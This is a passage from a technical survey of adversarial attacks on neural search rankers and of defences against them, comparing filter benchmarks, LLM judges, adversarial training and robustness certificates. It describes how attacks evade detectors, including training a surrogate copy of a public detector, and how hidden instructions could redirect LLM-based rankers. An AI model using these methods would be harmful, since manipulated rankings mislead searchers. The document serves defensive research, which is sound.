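| None | 44.2 | not reported | not reported | 90% |
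| Query words | 59.7 | 40.3% | 94.5% | 6% |
| PRADA | 113.4 | 13.4% | 64.2% | 53% |
| PAT | 72.1 | 9.3% | 49.8% | 58% |
| IDEM | 55.6 | 17.2% | 72.9% | 79% |
| Multi-granular | 53.5 | 6.2% | 40.3% | 87% |

IDEM has much lower perplexity than PRADA and PAT, but the spamicity filter flags it more often than either. Liu and colleagues attribute this to IDEM doing nothing to avoid query terms. An engine that used both a perplexity filter and a spamicity filter would therefore catch attacks that one of them misses.

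The multi-granular attack does better than the others on all four measures. It chooses its changes one at a time and learns from a reward that rises if a surrogate model gives the page a higher score and if ChatGPT rates the altered page as fluent and similar to the original. Without ChatGPT's rating, perplexity rises to 89.5, the spamicity filter flags 15.8% of pages at a threshold of 0.08, and readers mark only 58% as normal. Neither filter was part of the reward, so a general judgement of naturalness was enough to reduce detection by both. An attacker can therefore weaken a combination of filters without knowing exactly what they measure.

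This didn't make the attack less effective at raising documents' ranks. Against BERT, it moved 90.2% of documents ranked 30 to 60 into the top ten, compared with 85.6% for IDEM, and 36.9% of those at the bottom of the list of 100, compared with 25.8%. The reported average gains are less reliable. Documents chosen at random from ranks 30 to 60 start at about 45th on average, so the stated gain of 42.2 places would leave them at about 3rd. That can't be right if only 30.2% reached the top five, as the same results show.

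Like the original test of PRADA, this study and the topic-oriented one do not report how many untouched documents the spamicity filter flags. If the filter flagged 5% of untouched documents at the 0.08 threshold, for example, most of the 6.2% flagged after the multi-granular attack could be pages it would have flagged anyway.

Detection rates from one paper also don't carry over to another, even when the threshold is the same. At 0.08, the filter flagged 7.1% of PRADA's documents in the original study, 11.2% in the topic-oriented study and 13.4% in the multi-granular study. For stuffed documents, the figures were 81.0%, 67.6% and 40.3%. The multi-granular study allowed changes to only 25 words instead of 50, which could explain why stuffing was harder to detect there. But the lower limit should also have made PRADA harder to detect, and its rate rose instead. The rest of the difference probably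 comes from the choice of documents or how the filter estimates word rarity.

### One change for many searches

A shoe shop wants to appear in many searches about shoes, so a trigger that works for only one exact query is of limited use to it. In the topic-oriented attack, the attacker looks for one change that raises a page's ranking for a group of queries. Liu and colleagues built 200 groups of 20 similar queries from MS MARCO and a related log of Bing searches, and attacked ten low-ranked documents for each group.

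The new attack's five-word triggers raised every document for at least half the queries in its group, and raised 48.6% of documents for all of them. The average gain was 36.7 places. PAT, adapted to the same task, raised 27.5% of documents for every query, with an average gain of 21.6 places. But documents seldom rose far enough for searchers to see them. Only 6.5% reached the top ten with the new attack, and 1.3% with PAT. A change that has to suit 20 queries is evidently much weaker than one written for a single query.

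Stuffing the page with five words from the group's queries did almost as well, raising documents by an average of 32.6 places and putting 4.3% of them in the top ten. The new triggers may partly be a tidier form of keyword stuffing. For a group about all-inclusive resorts, the trigger was "all inclusive resort was", which lifted a hotel's page from an average rank of 98.5 to 18.3. The trigger suits the page's subject, but it's a sentence fragment made mostly of query words.

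Making these triggers look natural weakened them only slightly. Removing the constraints on fluency and fit raised the average gain from 36.7 to just 39.2 places, while the share of pages that readers marked as normal fell from 82% to 14%. For a version that replaced words with synonyms, the constraints reduced the gain by more, about six places. PAT's constraints had roughly halved the share of passages that reached the top 100. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that PAT's heavy losses came partly from a poor search for triggers and not only from the constraints.

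Liu and colleagues also tested retraining the ranker as a defence. In each of four rounds, they treated documents that had risen more than 20 places as abnormal and trained the ranker on them as examples of irrelevant text. The attacker could adapt between rounds. By the end, the new attack gained 17.4 places on average instead of 36.7, and only 0.8% of documents reached the top ten. The average gain from simple stuffing, which didn't adapt, fell from 32.6 places to 7.2.

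This is encouraging, but the rule would be risky on the real web because an honest page can also rise 20 places after a good update or when its subject is in the news. Liu and colleagues don't report whether, or by how much, the extra training made the results of ordinary searches worse.

### When the added sentence is true

If an added sentence is fluent, relevant and true, it isn't obvious that ranking the page higher is a mistake. Suppose a page about passport offices ranks 70th for a search about renewal times, and its owner adds a correct sentence saying renewals take three weeks. The page now deserves to rise because it answers the searcher's question, which leaves the searcher better off even though the owner may care only about traffic.

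Inserted sentences can be sorted into three kinds by their usefulness to the searcher, which a filter can judge from the text far more easily than the page owner's motive. The first kind adds a true fact that the searcher wants. The second restates the query, perhaps with a remark that many people ask about it, which raises the page's score without helping anyone. The third gives a false answer. IDEM could produce any of the three, because BART can't check facts and neither the coherence score nor the relevance score measures truth. EMPRA could move a fact from the top result, such as a company's delivery times, onto a page where it doesn't apply.

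The attack measures treat all three alike, because they count only changes in rank. A better test would have people grade each page's relevance before and after the change, without telling them which version they were reading. A rise in rank would then count as the ranker's error only if the grade didn't rise too, since a ranker should promote a page that has become more relevant. Without such grades, the 87.4% for IDEM is an upper limit on how often it causes MiniLM to wrongly promote a passage to the top ten, and the true figure could be a good deal lower.

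This doubt applies less to the results for the lowest-ranked passages. These were usually about something else, and 12 new words would seldom turn them into a good answer. IDEM moves 54.3% of them into the top ten, and most of those promotions are probably mistakes.

Adding true sentences to pages can also do harm when many sites do it. If every page on a subject gains a sentence tailored to each popular search, the ranker can no longer use such sentences to tell good pages from bad ones, and readers have more padding to get through. A filter that checks one page at a time will not detect this problem, which affects the search engine as a whole.

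### Rankers that are large language models

Each ranker in these experiments gives a page a relevance score. An engine can instead give a large language model, such as ChatGPT, written instructions, the query and several pages, and the model returns a ranking.

The multi-granular study comes closest to testing this. Despite its name, one of its targets, RankLLM, is a version of DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than ChatGPT, trained to reproduce ChatGPT's rankings. It has learned some of ChatGPT's preferences, but it doesn't follow written instructions.

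This ranker was slightly harder to fool than BERT. IDEM moved 79.2% of documents from ranks 30 to 60 into the ranker's top ten, compared with 85.6% for BERT, and the multi-granular attack moved 85.8%, compared with 90.2%. Liu and colleagues conclude that learning from a large language model makes a ranker more robust. They may be right, but this ranker also has a different design from BERT and ranks a little better on ordinary searches. Either difference could explain a gap of four to six points.

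Whether the attacks carry over to a large language model that does the ranking itself depends on the kind of text. Persuasive text, such as IDEM's sentences or claims that a product is the most trusted or the most popular, is meant to make a page seem like a better answer. A language model also ranks pages by relevance, so such text could well influence it. But a model that compares several pages side by side might detect that one of them repeats the question without answering it. The small drop for RankLLM is weak evidence that persuasive text would still work to some extent.

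A hidden instruction works differently because it is addressed to the model rather than the reader. It might tell the model to put this page first, for instance. It can succeed because the model receives the engine's instructions and the page's text together and may confuse the two. BERT and MiniLM have no written instructions to override, so such a command would be just another irrelevant sentence to them, and experiments on those rankers can't show how serious this threat is.

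Hidden instructions and persuasive text also call for different defences. An engine can look for text that addresses a machine, remove text that visitors can't see, and train its model to treat everything on a page as material to judge. None of this would stop a visible, persuasive sentence. Testing whether a model resists hidden instructions also does little to show whether it overrates pages that contain self-promotion. Liu and colleagues name direct attacks on large language models as a subject for future work.

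### Fixed lists and missing signals

All five studies start with pages already on the candidate list, which probably inflates the results of some methods more than others. An IDEM sentence usually adds query words, which should raise the page's BM25 score. PRADA may replace words that BM25 was matching, and so remove a page from the candidate list even while raising its reranker score.

Most of the tests also change only one page and keep the rest of the list fixed. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of changing the collection and retraining the ranker. When they added documents, the average gain of the topic-oriented triggers fell only from 36.7 to 34.2 places, but the share in the top ten halved, from 6.5% to 3.2%. When they removed documents, the average gain rose to 55.3 places and the share to 15.8%. Attacks should therefore be more effective for obscure searches with few good answers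 than for popular ones. They should also lose some of their effect if several sites use them for the same search, since those sites would be competing for the same ten places.

Page length also matters, because a 12-word sentence adds about a fifth to the average MS MARCO passage but only about 1% to the average document. The multi-granular study suggests that IDEM still works on documents, but the study used only the first 512 tokens of each. An engine that reads a long page in sections, or gives less weight to its opening, could respond quite differently.

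None of these rankers uses links, site history or reputation, so the experiments don't show how much of a gain would remain in a search engine that does. Wu and colleagues wrote that trying PRADA on a real search engine would be valuable, but they tested it only on their own BERT ranker.

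## Benchmarks for detectors, unseen attacks and the cost of false alarms

Most of the filter tests so far came from researchers who wanted to show that their own attacks could evade the filters. The 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, which supplied the filter thresholds, focuses on defence. It provides a benchmark for comparing detectors on the same texts. Unlike the attack papers, it also measures how well detectors identify unseen attacks and how removing the pages they flag affects ordinary search results.

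### The texts in the benchmark

Chen and colleagues took 50,000 training queries from MS MARCO and nearly 7,000 more for tuning and testing. For each query, BM25 found up to 1,000 passages and MiniLM ranked them. The researchers then picked three passages ranked between 51 and 1,000, and altered one with PRADA's synonyms, one with a PAT trigger and one with an IDEM sentence.

The dataset includes an altered passage only if MiniLM ranked it higher than the original. That left 143,897 examples for training, 10,079 for tuning and 10,065 for testing. In the training set, IDEM succeeded almost every time, while PAT failed on about 5% of passages and PRADA on about 7%.

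Leaving out failed attacks is reasonable, because they don't harm the ranking and a detector shouldn't get credit for catching them. But spammers can't always tell which edits will work and will publish some that fail, so the results don't show what share of a spammer's total output a detector would catch. The threshold for counting an attack as successful is also low. Chen and colleagues warn that some texts, probably PRADA's, may not rise in the ranking on another machine, because slight differences in computation can cancel their small gains.

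### One passage at a time

In the simpler of the benchmark's two tasks, the detector classifies single passages, half of them original and half manipulated. The table shows results for detectors tuned or trained on all three attacks.

| Detector | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spamicity | 25.8% | 44.7% | 68.9% | 59.2% |
| Perplexity | 76.4% | 45.4% | 27.6% | 61.4% |
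| Linguistic acceptability | 85.8% | 86.6% | 44.5% | 73.1% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 99.6% | 99.9% | 93.6% | 98.0% |

A detector that flagged nothing would score 50%, so the results for spamicity and perplexity are poor. Spamicity flags fewer of the texts altered by PRADA (25.8%) than of the originals (28.1%), presumably because replacing words with synonyms breaks up repetition.

The two filters catch different attacks, which is an argument for using both. But each flags more than a quarter of honest passages at these settings, and if their false alarms were independent, discarding everything that either one flagged would remove about 47% of honest text.

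The classifier looks like the clear choice only for attacks that were in its training data. Chen and colleagues trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each of three attacks and tested each copy on all three.

| Trained on | PRADA caught | PAT caught | IDEM caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 99.8% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
| PAT | 11.6% | 99.9% | 0.17% |
| IDEM | 2.18% | 11.7% | 96.1% |

The detector trained on PAT caught about six of 3,472 IDEM texts. Its accuracy was still 50.0%, because it passes nearly every text and half the texts in the test were unmanipulated. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to random guessing, but random guessing would catch about half of the IDEM texts. A search engine that relied on this detector would see few false alarms and might conclude that nothing was wrong.

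Detectors built on BERT did slightly worse on familiar attacks and slightly better on new ones, catching 3% to 27% of texts from an attack they weren't trained on. A BERT detector that was also given the query transferred best, catching 46.1% of PAT's texts after training on IDEM. Chen and colleagues suggest this result reflects the similarity of the two attacks, and both do insert text. But similarity can't fully explain it, because training on PAT helped much less with IDEM. Perhaps a detector that has learned to spot fluent insertions can also spot clumsy ones, but not the other way round.

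The near-perfect scores on familiar attacks may also be misleading. Each attack is a computer program that may leave marks unrelated to manipulation, such as lost capital letters or odd spacing. A classifier could learn those marks and then miss the same kind of insertion made with different software. The benchmark doesn't test for this.

By contrast, the acceptability filter was not trained on any attacks, and it is right 73% of the time whether Chen and colleagues set its threshold using PRADA, PAT or all three attacks. A search company could generate its own examples of every published attack, train a classifier on them and use the acceptability filter for the rest. But an unpublished attack that produces good sentences, as IDEM does, would still get past both most of the time.

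### What filtering does to search results

A search engine has to check a whole list of pages, nearly all of them unmanipulated. For their second task, Chen and colleagues put the manipulated passages back among the 1,000 candidates for each query, so each list contained at most three of them. The detector discarded whatever it flagged, and MiniLM ranked the rest. The classifiers had trained on all three attacks, so this part of the benchmark doesn't test them on unseen attacks.

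| Detector | Threshold | MRR@10 | Relevant passages discarded per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, before the attack | – | 0.392 | – |
| None, after the attack | – | 0.360 | – |
| Spamicity | 0.16 | 0.122 | 74 |
| Perplexity | 44.0 | 0.273 | 31 |
| Acceptability | 0.67 | 0.304 | 26 |
| RoBERTa, passage only | 0.50 | 0.384 | 2 |
| BERT, passage only | 0.99 | 0.386 | 2 |
| RoBERTa, passage and query | 0.50 | 0.345 | 13 |
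| BERT, passage and query | 0.50 | 0.280 | 29 |

The attacks lowered MRR@10 less than one might expect. Nearly three manipulated passages entered each list, but on average only about 0.4 of them overtook the relevant passage, and the others don't affect the score.

All three simple filters harmed the rankings more than the attacks did, because a query scores zero if a filter discards its only passage labelled as relevant. When Chen and colleagues chose new thresholds to give the best rankings, the filters flagged almost nothing. They caught at most 1.2% of manipulated passages, and MRR@10 stayed at about 0.36.

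Spamicity did by far the worst. It flagged 30% of honest passages in the lists, only slightly more than the 26% each for perplexity and acceptability, but it discarded more than twice as many relevant passages as they did. Chen and colleagues used the spamicity program released with PAT, and these results are what one would expect if that program counts mainly the query's words. The results may therefore be weak evidence about Zhou and colleagues' original formula, which ignores the query.

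The best classifier recovered about four fifths of the loss in MRR@10. Part of that recovery may be an artefact, because MRR@10 also rises when a detector removes an honest passage that ranks above the labelled one. At the standard threshold of 0.50, RoBERTa removed 25 such honest passages per 100 queries, compared with 40 manipulated ones. Some of the 25 may have been good answers that no editor had labelled.

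### Why seeing the query backfires

Manipulation is an attempt to match a query, so showing the detector the query as well as the passage can help it classify single passages, but it harms the ranking. With the query, RoBERTa's accuracy on single passages rises from 98.0% to 99.4%, and in the ranked lists it flags 0.8% of honest passages instead of 1.6%. But it discards about six times as many relevant passages as it does without the query, and MRR@10 falls below its level with no detector.

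Chen and colleagues explain that the detector has become something like a relevance model. The design of their benchmark makes this almost unavoidable. The unmanipulated training examples are passages ranked 51st or lower, so most have little to do with the query. The manipulated examples are similar passages that an attack has made look more relevant. A detector that sees both the query and the passage can therefore separate the two groups well by treating a close match as a sign of manipulation. This shortcut works in the single-passage test, which draws its unmanipulated passages from the same ranks, but in a real list of results it flags the page the searcher wants.

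A detector that sees only the passage can't take this shortcut and has to look for signs of manipulation in the writing. Another possible remedy is to add relevant, unaltered passages to the training data and label them honest. This might help a detector make better use of the query, for example by noticing that one sentence matches it far better than the rest of the page does, but Chen and colleagues didn't try it. They tried raising the threshold to 0.99, which improved MRR@10 only slightly for RoBERTa with the query, from 0.345 to 0.356.

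### The base rate

The figure of 98.0% accuracy sounds good enough to act on, but it comes from a test with equal numbers of honest and manipulated passages. In the ranked lists, RoBERTa without the query passes 98.4% of honest passages and catches 97.7% of manipulated ones. With 3 manipulated passages among 1,000, it flags

$$997\times 0.016\approx 16\ \text{honest passages}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 3\times 0.977\approx 2.9\ \text{manipulated ones}$$

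About five in every six flagged passages are therefore unmanipulated. The simple filters are far worse. At the thresholds above, the perplexity filter would flag about 261 unmanipulated passages and one or two manipulated ones.

More generally, if a share $p$ of pages is manipulated, the detector catches a share $r$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of honest pages, then the share of flagged pages that are really manipulated is

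$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

With $r$ and $f$ fixed at RoBERTa's values, the answer depends almost entirely on how common manipulation is.

| Share of pages manipulated | Share of flagged pages that are manipulated |
|---|---|
| 13.8% | 91% |
| 0.3% | 16% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% |

The top row uses the share of pages that Ntoulas and colleagues judged to be spam in 2004. Against spam that common, a detector with these error rates would be very useful. For fluent insertions on otherwise normal pages, nobody has published a reliable estimate of $p$, and the 0.3% in the middle row only reflects how Chen and colleagues built their lists. If 0.3% of pages were manipulated, the detector could flag no more than about 0.3% of honest pages, a fifth of RoBERTa's rate, for even half of its flags to be right.

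A false-alarm rate of 16 passages in 1,000 would affect even the few results that searchers look at. If the false alarms fell evenly across the list, about one search in seven would lose at least one honest page from its top ten. A detector that ignores the query gives a page the same score in every search, so if it wrongly flags a repair manual because of how it is written, it will remove that manual from the results of every search it could have answered.

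The true number of mistakes might be lower than 16, because the benchmark treats every original passage as honest. The passages come from web pages that Bing ranked highly, and some of their authors must have written with rankings in mind. If the classifier flags a passage by one of these authors, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. Training on the original passages also teaches a classifier that the manipulation already in them is normal.

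### Removing pages or moving them down

An engine doesn't have to delete the pages it flags. If five in six flags are wrong, deletion is worthwhile only if leaving a manipulated page in place does more than five times as much harm as removing an honest one. That could well be true of a fake pharmacy, but it probably isn't true of a travel page with one inserted sentence.

A milder penalty would move flagged pages down by, say, five places. An honest page that belongs at the top would fall to sixth, where a patient searcher could still find it, and would add 0.17 to the MRR calculation instead of nothing. But a page that an attack had lifted from 70th to 3rd would fall only to 8th. Any attack that moves a page from below 50th into the top ten gains at least 41 places, and a penalty large enough to cancel that gain would also push honest pages too far down for most searchers to find them. Mild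 demotion therefore suits weak attacks, such as the one-word edits that gain around ten places, and does little against IDEM.

Few studies test actual penalties, and the closest one uses a severe penalty. In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) moved flagged items to the bottom of lists of about ten items, mostly Amazon products, ranked by a large language model. They compared this with two defences applied to every item: rewriting the descriptions in neutral language and shortening them to 500 characters. On a subset of 120 queries with 105 successful attacks, moving flagged items down and shortening descriptions each blocked 104 attacks, while rewriting blocked 98. The harm to honest items differed much more. Moving flagged items down pushed 6 of 1,078 honest items out of the top three, compared with 43 for rewriting and 48 for shortening.

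Those results support acting on individual pages, at least when the detector is accurate and one item in ten is manipulated. If only 3 items in 1,000 were manipulated, the same detector would flag about four honest items for every manipulated one. Yu and colleagues also record which check raised each flag, so an engine can tell a seller why it acted.

An engine could also ignore a suspicious edit and rank the page on its earlier text. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume this in *GEO-Bench* when they calculate how much rank an attack keeps after filtering, although they don't propose it as a policy. A legitimate page flagged by mistake would then lose only the benefit of its latest update. The approach wouldn't work for a page that contained the manipulation from the start.

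### Language models as detectors

Both of these 2026 studies use a large language model as a judge. Unlike a trained classifier, such a judge needs no examples of an attack, because its instructions describe what to look for. This could in principle solve the problem of unseen attacks.

The judge in *SCI-Defense* scores a text for five persuasive devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. In practice, a text is flagged when its strongest device reaches about 0.8 out of 1. Yu and colleagues added two checks that take less computation, one for garbled strings and one for exaggerated relevance.

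Yu and colleagues tested 1,152 attacks of two kinds. One added a step-by-step analysis ending in a recommendation, and the other added invented customer reviews. The system caught 89.6% of the analyses and 96.2% of the reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. On passages from MS MARCO, the part of the test closest to web search, it caught only 50% of the analyses and 77% of the reviews, though this part had just 96 queries. Yu and colleagues suggest that detection was lower there because an argument for an informational page sounds less like a sales pitch.

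A simple length check that flagged any text over 3,437 characters as manipulated did almost as well. It caught 87.2% and 80.2% of the attacks with 1.1% false alarms, because the attacks had made the texts several times longer. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings, the length check became useless, while the judge could still tell the two groups apart fairly well on average. But at its normal threshold, the judge missed nearly all the shortened attacks that worked.

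The researchers also tested perplexity on short windows of text, splitting each text into windows of ten tokens and scoring it by the window with the highest perplexity. To keep false alarms near 1% on their data, they had to set the threshold at 20,000, compared with 44 for whole passages in the tests by Chen and colleagues, evidently because honest product text contains some very strange windows. A filter of this kind caught 2.8% of the analyses and 5.4% of the reviews.

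Yu and colleagues then tried other types of attack without changing any thresholds. The system caught all 120 texts with invented endorsements and all 120 with invented popularity. It caught 25% of texts stuffed with search terms, and one of 120 that listed every conceivable use for the product. The judge flagged none of 1,776 strings that another research group had optimised to raise an item's rank, while the perplexity check caught 22%. The judge can therefore detect unseen attacks, provided they persuade in one of the ways its instructions describe. It doesn't check whether a sentence is true or relevant, and the study didn't test it on IDEM. A short, neutral sentence that links a page to a query might well score close to zero on all five devices.

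There are other reasons for caution. GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the items and judged them. Using one model for all three tasks may have made the attacks easier to recognise, although a stronger model from the same family gave similar verdicts. The researchers also disclose that they changed the design once after seeing test results. The system is already in commercial use at TopCited.ai, which the paper lists as an affiliation.

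*GEO-Bench* uses a broader test, in which the judge checks whether a text contains anything meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. Nimase and colleagues applied 15 methods of raising an item's rank to 729 texts, again mostly product descriptions. They set the judge's threshold so that it flagged 6% of the original texts. In the table, a gain of 1 means moving from last place to first, and the final column shows results with an added filter for promotional words.

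| Method | Gain | Flagged by the judge | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after judge and word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised string (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |
| General rewrite | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Repeated trials against the ranker (TAP) | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |

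The judge caught all the StealthRank strings, which hardly worked, but did much worse on the more effective methods. For the general rewrite, it scored a rewritten text above an original 91% of the time (an AUC of 0.91). At a fixed threshold, however, it caught fewer than a third of the rewrites, and most of those it caught hadn't helped the item. More than 90% of the items that this method moved into first place passed the judge. The same was true of the authoritative rewrites. This supports Chen and colleagues' decision to leave out failed attacks, since a detector can score well by catching attacks that don't work.

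Adding the word filter cut the gains further because it caught different texts, but the two together flagged 10% of originals. At that rate, they would flag about 100 unmanipulated pages in a list of 1,000 with 3 manipulated pages.

Thresholds didn't transfer well between collections either. When Nimase and colleagues set the judge to flag 5% of honest texts across four collections, it flagged 43% of honest texts in the fifth. That collection has only 30 texts, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the increase is too large to be explained by chance. A web search engine covers far more kinds of writing than five sets of short lists, and would probably need many thresholds or a judge whose scores are comparable across all of them.

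Not every flagged rewrite should necessarily count as a success for the detector. Some of the methods in *GEO-Bench* are ordinary editing, such as adding statistics or quotations, and buyers may be better informed if the additions are true. Yu and colleagues tried to separate legitimate editing from manipulation by deciding in advance that four styles of rewriting, including plainer language and better flow, were legitimate. Their system flagged 1.7% of those rewrites, close to its rate for untouched text. *GEO-Flag* (2026) also addresses how to detect this kind of optimisation in web content.

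### Newer attack texts

A detector trained on PRADA, PAT and IDEM gets no examples written by a modern language model. Khosrojerdi, Bigdeli and colleagues supply such examples in *Datasets for Supervised Adversarial Attacks on Neural Rankers*. They gave Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter language model, a query, a low-ranked MS MARCO passage and the five top results, and had it write a sentence to insert into the passage. MiniLM then ranked the altered passage. If the passage missed the top ten, Qwen3 tried again using its best attempts so far, for up to five rounds.

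The Gold dataset contains the best insertion for each of 10,000 query-passage pairs. Half the passages started between ranks 51 and 100, and 62.2% of these reached the top ten. The rest started at the bottom of the list, and 29.1% of them did. The Diamond dataset keeps only the 5,580 strongest cases, in which passages rose from ranks 51–100 into the top ten or from the bottom into the top 50.

The most useful feature for testing defences is a rule that the added sentence must not answer the query. With IDEM, a passage might rise in the ranking because it has gained a true and relevant fact. If the sentences here follow the rule, a rise is much more likely to be a ranking error. The paper reports no human check that the sentences follow it.

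Khosrojerdi and colleagues report average scores for the text but neither train nor test a detector. In the Gold dataset, average acceptability falls only from 0.78 to 0.77 for the higher-ranked passages and stays at 0.72 for the lowest, so a grammar filter would probably catch very few of the insertions without also flagging many originals. Average perplexity rises from 37.3 to 42.4 for the higher-ranked passages and from 51.4 to 67.4 for the lowest. A perplexity filter might therefore do slightly better than it does on IDEM, though we can't tell from averages how many texts would cross a threshold. A detector could also exploit the position of the insertions, since nearly two thirds are at the very start of the passage.

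The datasets have so far helped attackers more directly than defenders. In *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026), the same six researchers later trained language models to write such sentences. They checked the results with an acceptability classifier and a spamicity filter, but not with a trained detector or a language-model judge. An obvious next experiment is to run the classifiers from the 2023 benchmark on the Gold texts. They would probably miss most of these texts, because they transferred so badly between three older attacks.

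### Attackers who know the detector

In all these tests, the attacker knew at most part of the defence. PAT and IDEM are designed to produce natural text in general, but Chen and colleagues didn't adapt either one to evade the classifiers trained to detect it. No attacker in *GEO-Bench* could see the judge's verdicts. TAP was instructed to avoid promotional words, which amounts to a warning about the word filter, but 44% of its texts contained one. Yu and colleagues tried shortened attacks and an attack that mixes several kinds of persuasion subtly enough that none stands out. Their system caught 26% of the texts from this last attack. They leave testing against an attacker who knows the whole system to future work.

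The published detection rates are therefore probably closer to a best case. The multi-granular attack made two filters less effective even though it was designed without information about them, and an attacker could also include a detector's output in the reward that guides the attack. Because the 2023 benchmark is public, anyone can train a copy of its classifiers and check a text against them before publishing it. This applies the surrogate method to the filter instead of the ranker. It would be harder against a search engine's private detector, because the attacker would see only that a page had failed to rise or had disappeared, not why.

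Evading a detector can also weaken an attack. In *SCI-Defense*, the unmodified attacks put their item in the top three in 51% of cases, but versions short enough to pass the length check did so in only 17.5% to 19%. The length check was crude and easy to evade, yet it still removed nearly two thirds of the attack's success. Detection rates alone don't measure this effect, so a fairer test would let attackers adapt to each detector and then measure how far they can still raise an item's rank.

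## Rankers trained or proved to resist manipulation

Because filters can miss manipulated pages, a search engine can also try to make its ranker harder to mislead, so that a trigger has little effect even when nobody detects it. In their 2024 survey, Liu and colleagues distinguish empirical defences, which researchers test against actual attacks, from certified robustness, which comes with a proof. Both can make ordinary results worse, because a ranker that reacts less to changes in wording may also react less to the words that make a page relevant.

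### Training on attacked lists

Adversarial training shows the ranker manipulated texts while it is still learning. In the simplest version, engineers just add attacked passages to the training data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, proposed a version called PIAT, which trains the ranker to keep its results in the same order before and after an attack. It minimises

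$$L=\lambda L_{\text{nat}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{adv}}$$

$L_{\text{nat}}$ is an ordinary ranking loss, which falls as the ranker scores the relevant passage further above the others. $L_{\text{adv}}$ measures how much an attack disturbs the list. The constant $\lambda$, normally 0.5, sets the balance between them.

$L_{\text{adv}}$ needs no relevance labels. The ranker orders a set of candidate passages, the researchers attack some of them, and the ranker scores the set again. The loss depends on how probable the original order is under the new scores. In one version of PIAT, if the passages in their original order now score $s_1,\ldots,s_n$, the loss for a query is

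$$L_{\text{adv}}=-\log\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\cdots+e^{s_n}}$$

With three passages that score 3, 2 and 1, the loss is 0.72. If an attack lifts the last passage from 1 to 4, the loss rises to 3.53, and training adjusts the ranker to shrink that jump. Training also includes $L_{\text{nat}}$ because this penalty alone could favour a ranker that barely uses the text and so seldom changes its order.

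To train the ranker, Liu and colleagues attacked ten passages for each of 100,000 queries, replacing up to 20 words per passage with synonyms, as PRADA does. They tested the ranker on 1,000 other queries, attacking nine of the 100 passages listed for each query, one from each block of ten between ranks 11 and 100. The table shows their results for BERT.

| Training | MRR@10, ordinary lists | MRR@10, attacked lists | Attacked passages that rose |
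|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.383 | 0.323 | 92.1% |
| With random synonym swaps | 0.371 | 0.332 | 63.2% |
| Simple adversarial training | 0.374 | 0.345 | 55.1% |
| PIAT | 0.391 | 0.371 | 38.3% |

The attack lowered the standard ranker's MRR@10 by 0.061 and the PIAT ranker's by only 0.021. PIAT also did slightly better than standard training on ordinary lists, while the two simpler methods did slightly worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the unlabelled passages used in PIAT's training. There is still a trade-off between ordinary results and robustness, though. Setting $\lambda$ very low made ordinary results clearly worse for a small gain in robustness, and setting it very high did the reverse.

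The final column probably overstates how many attacks still work, because it counts any rise. Under BM25, which the attack was not designed to fool, 56.4% of the altered passages also rose. With nine passages changing at once, some will move up only because others move down.

PIAT adds no computation to a search, since the trained ranker is the same size as before. However, it first requires generating about a million attacked passages, which the researchers concede could be time-consuming.

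### Attacks missing from the training data

PIAT was trained and tested on the same kind of attack, so its results are close to a best case. Liu and colleagues leave other attacks to future work. Retraining on the topic-oriented triggers described earlier roughly halved the triggers' gains, but that experiment also used the same attack for training and testing.

In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of how adversarial training transfers. They trained one copy of BERT on PAT triggers and another with PGD, a method that shifts the numbers representing each word in whatever direction most increases the ranker's error, without using real attack texts. They then ran four attacks on passages for the TREC 2019 queries.

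Training on PAT triggers cut PRADA's success rate from 78.6% to 31.0%, and the success rate of pasting in the query from 92.9% to 57.1%. It reduced PAT's own success rate only slightly, from 29.3% to 26.8%. Detectors showed nearly the opposite pattern, learning to catch the attack they were trained on and little else. PGD training also helped against PRADA, but it raised the success rate of natural collisions from 51.2% to 75.6%. It also made ordinary searches worse, with an MRR@10 of 0.826, compared with 0.871 for plain BERT.

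Nearly all of these percentages are based on 41 or 42 cases, so the change for PAT amounts to a single passage. The larger changes are probably real. Training an engine on one attack may therefore give it some protection against others, but its operators can't tell in advance which ones, and it may become more vulnerable to some.

### What a certificate promises

The definition of a robustness certificate for search comes from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models*. Let $S_d$ be the set of all permitted altered versions of a page $d$. A ranker has certified top-$K$ robustness on a list of results if

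$$\text{Rank}(q,d')>K\quad\text{for every page } d \text{ below position } K \text{ and every } d'\in S_d$$

No permitted change can then bring a page from outside the top $K$ into it. A page can still climb below the top $K$, for example from 60th to 40th when $K$ is 10. The definition applies to one list at a time, so researchers report the certified robust query rate, which is the share of test queries whose lists they can certify.

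Nobody can check every altered version of a page, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words. CertDR, a defence built by Wu and colleagues, instead makes many copies of a page, replaces each word in each copy with a random choice from a list of similar words, and averages the ranker's scores over the copies.

Suppose an attacker changes *quick* to *fast*. If both words have nearly the same swap list, the random copies of the two versions look nearly the same, and so do their average scores. For each word $w$, let $o_w$ be the smallest overlap between its swap list and that of any of its synonyms, as a share of the list. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can then rise by at most

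$$o_d=1-\prod_{w}o_w$$

where the product runs over the words that the attacker may change. A list is certified if the page at position $K$ leads the page at $K+1$ by more than the largest $o_d$ of any page below position $K$.

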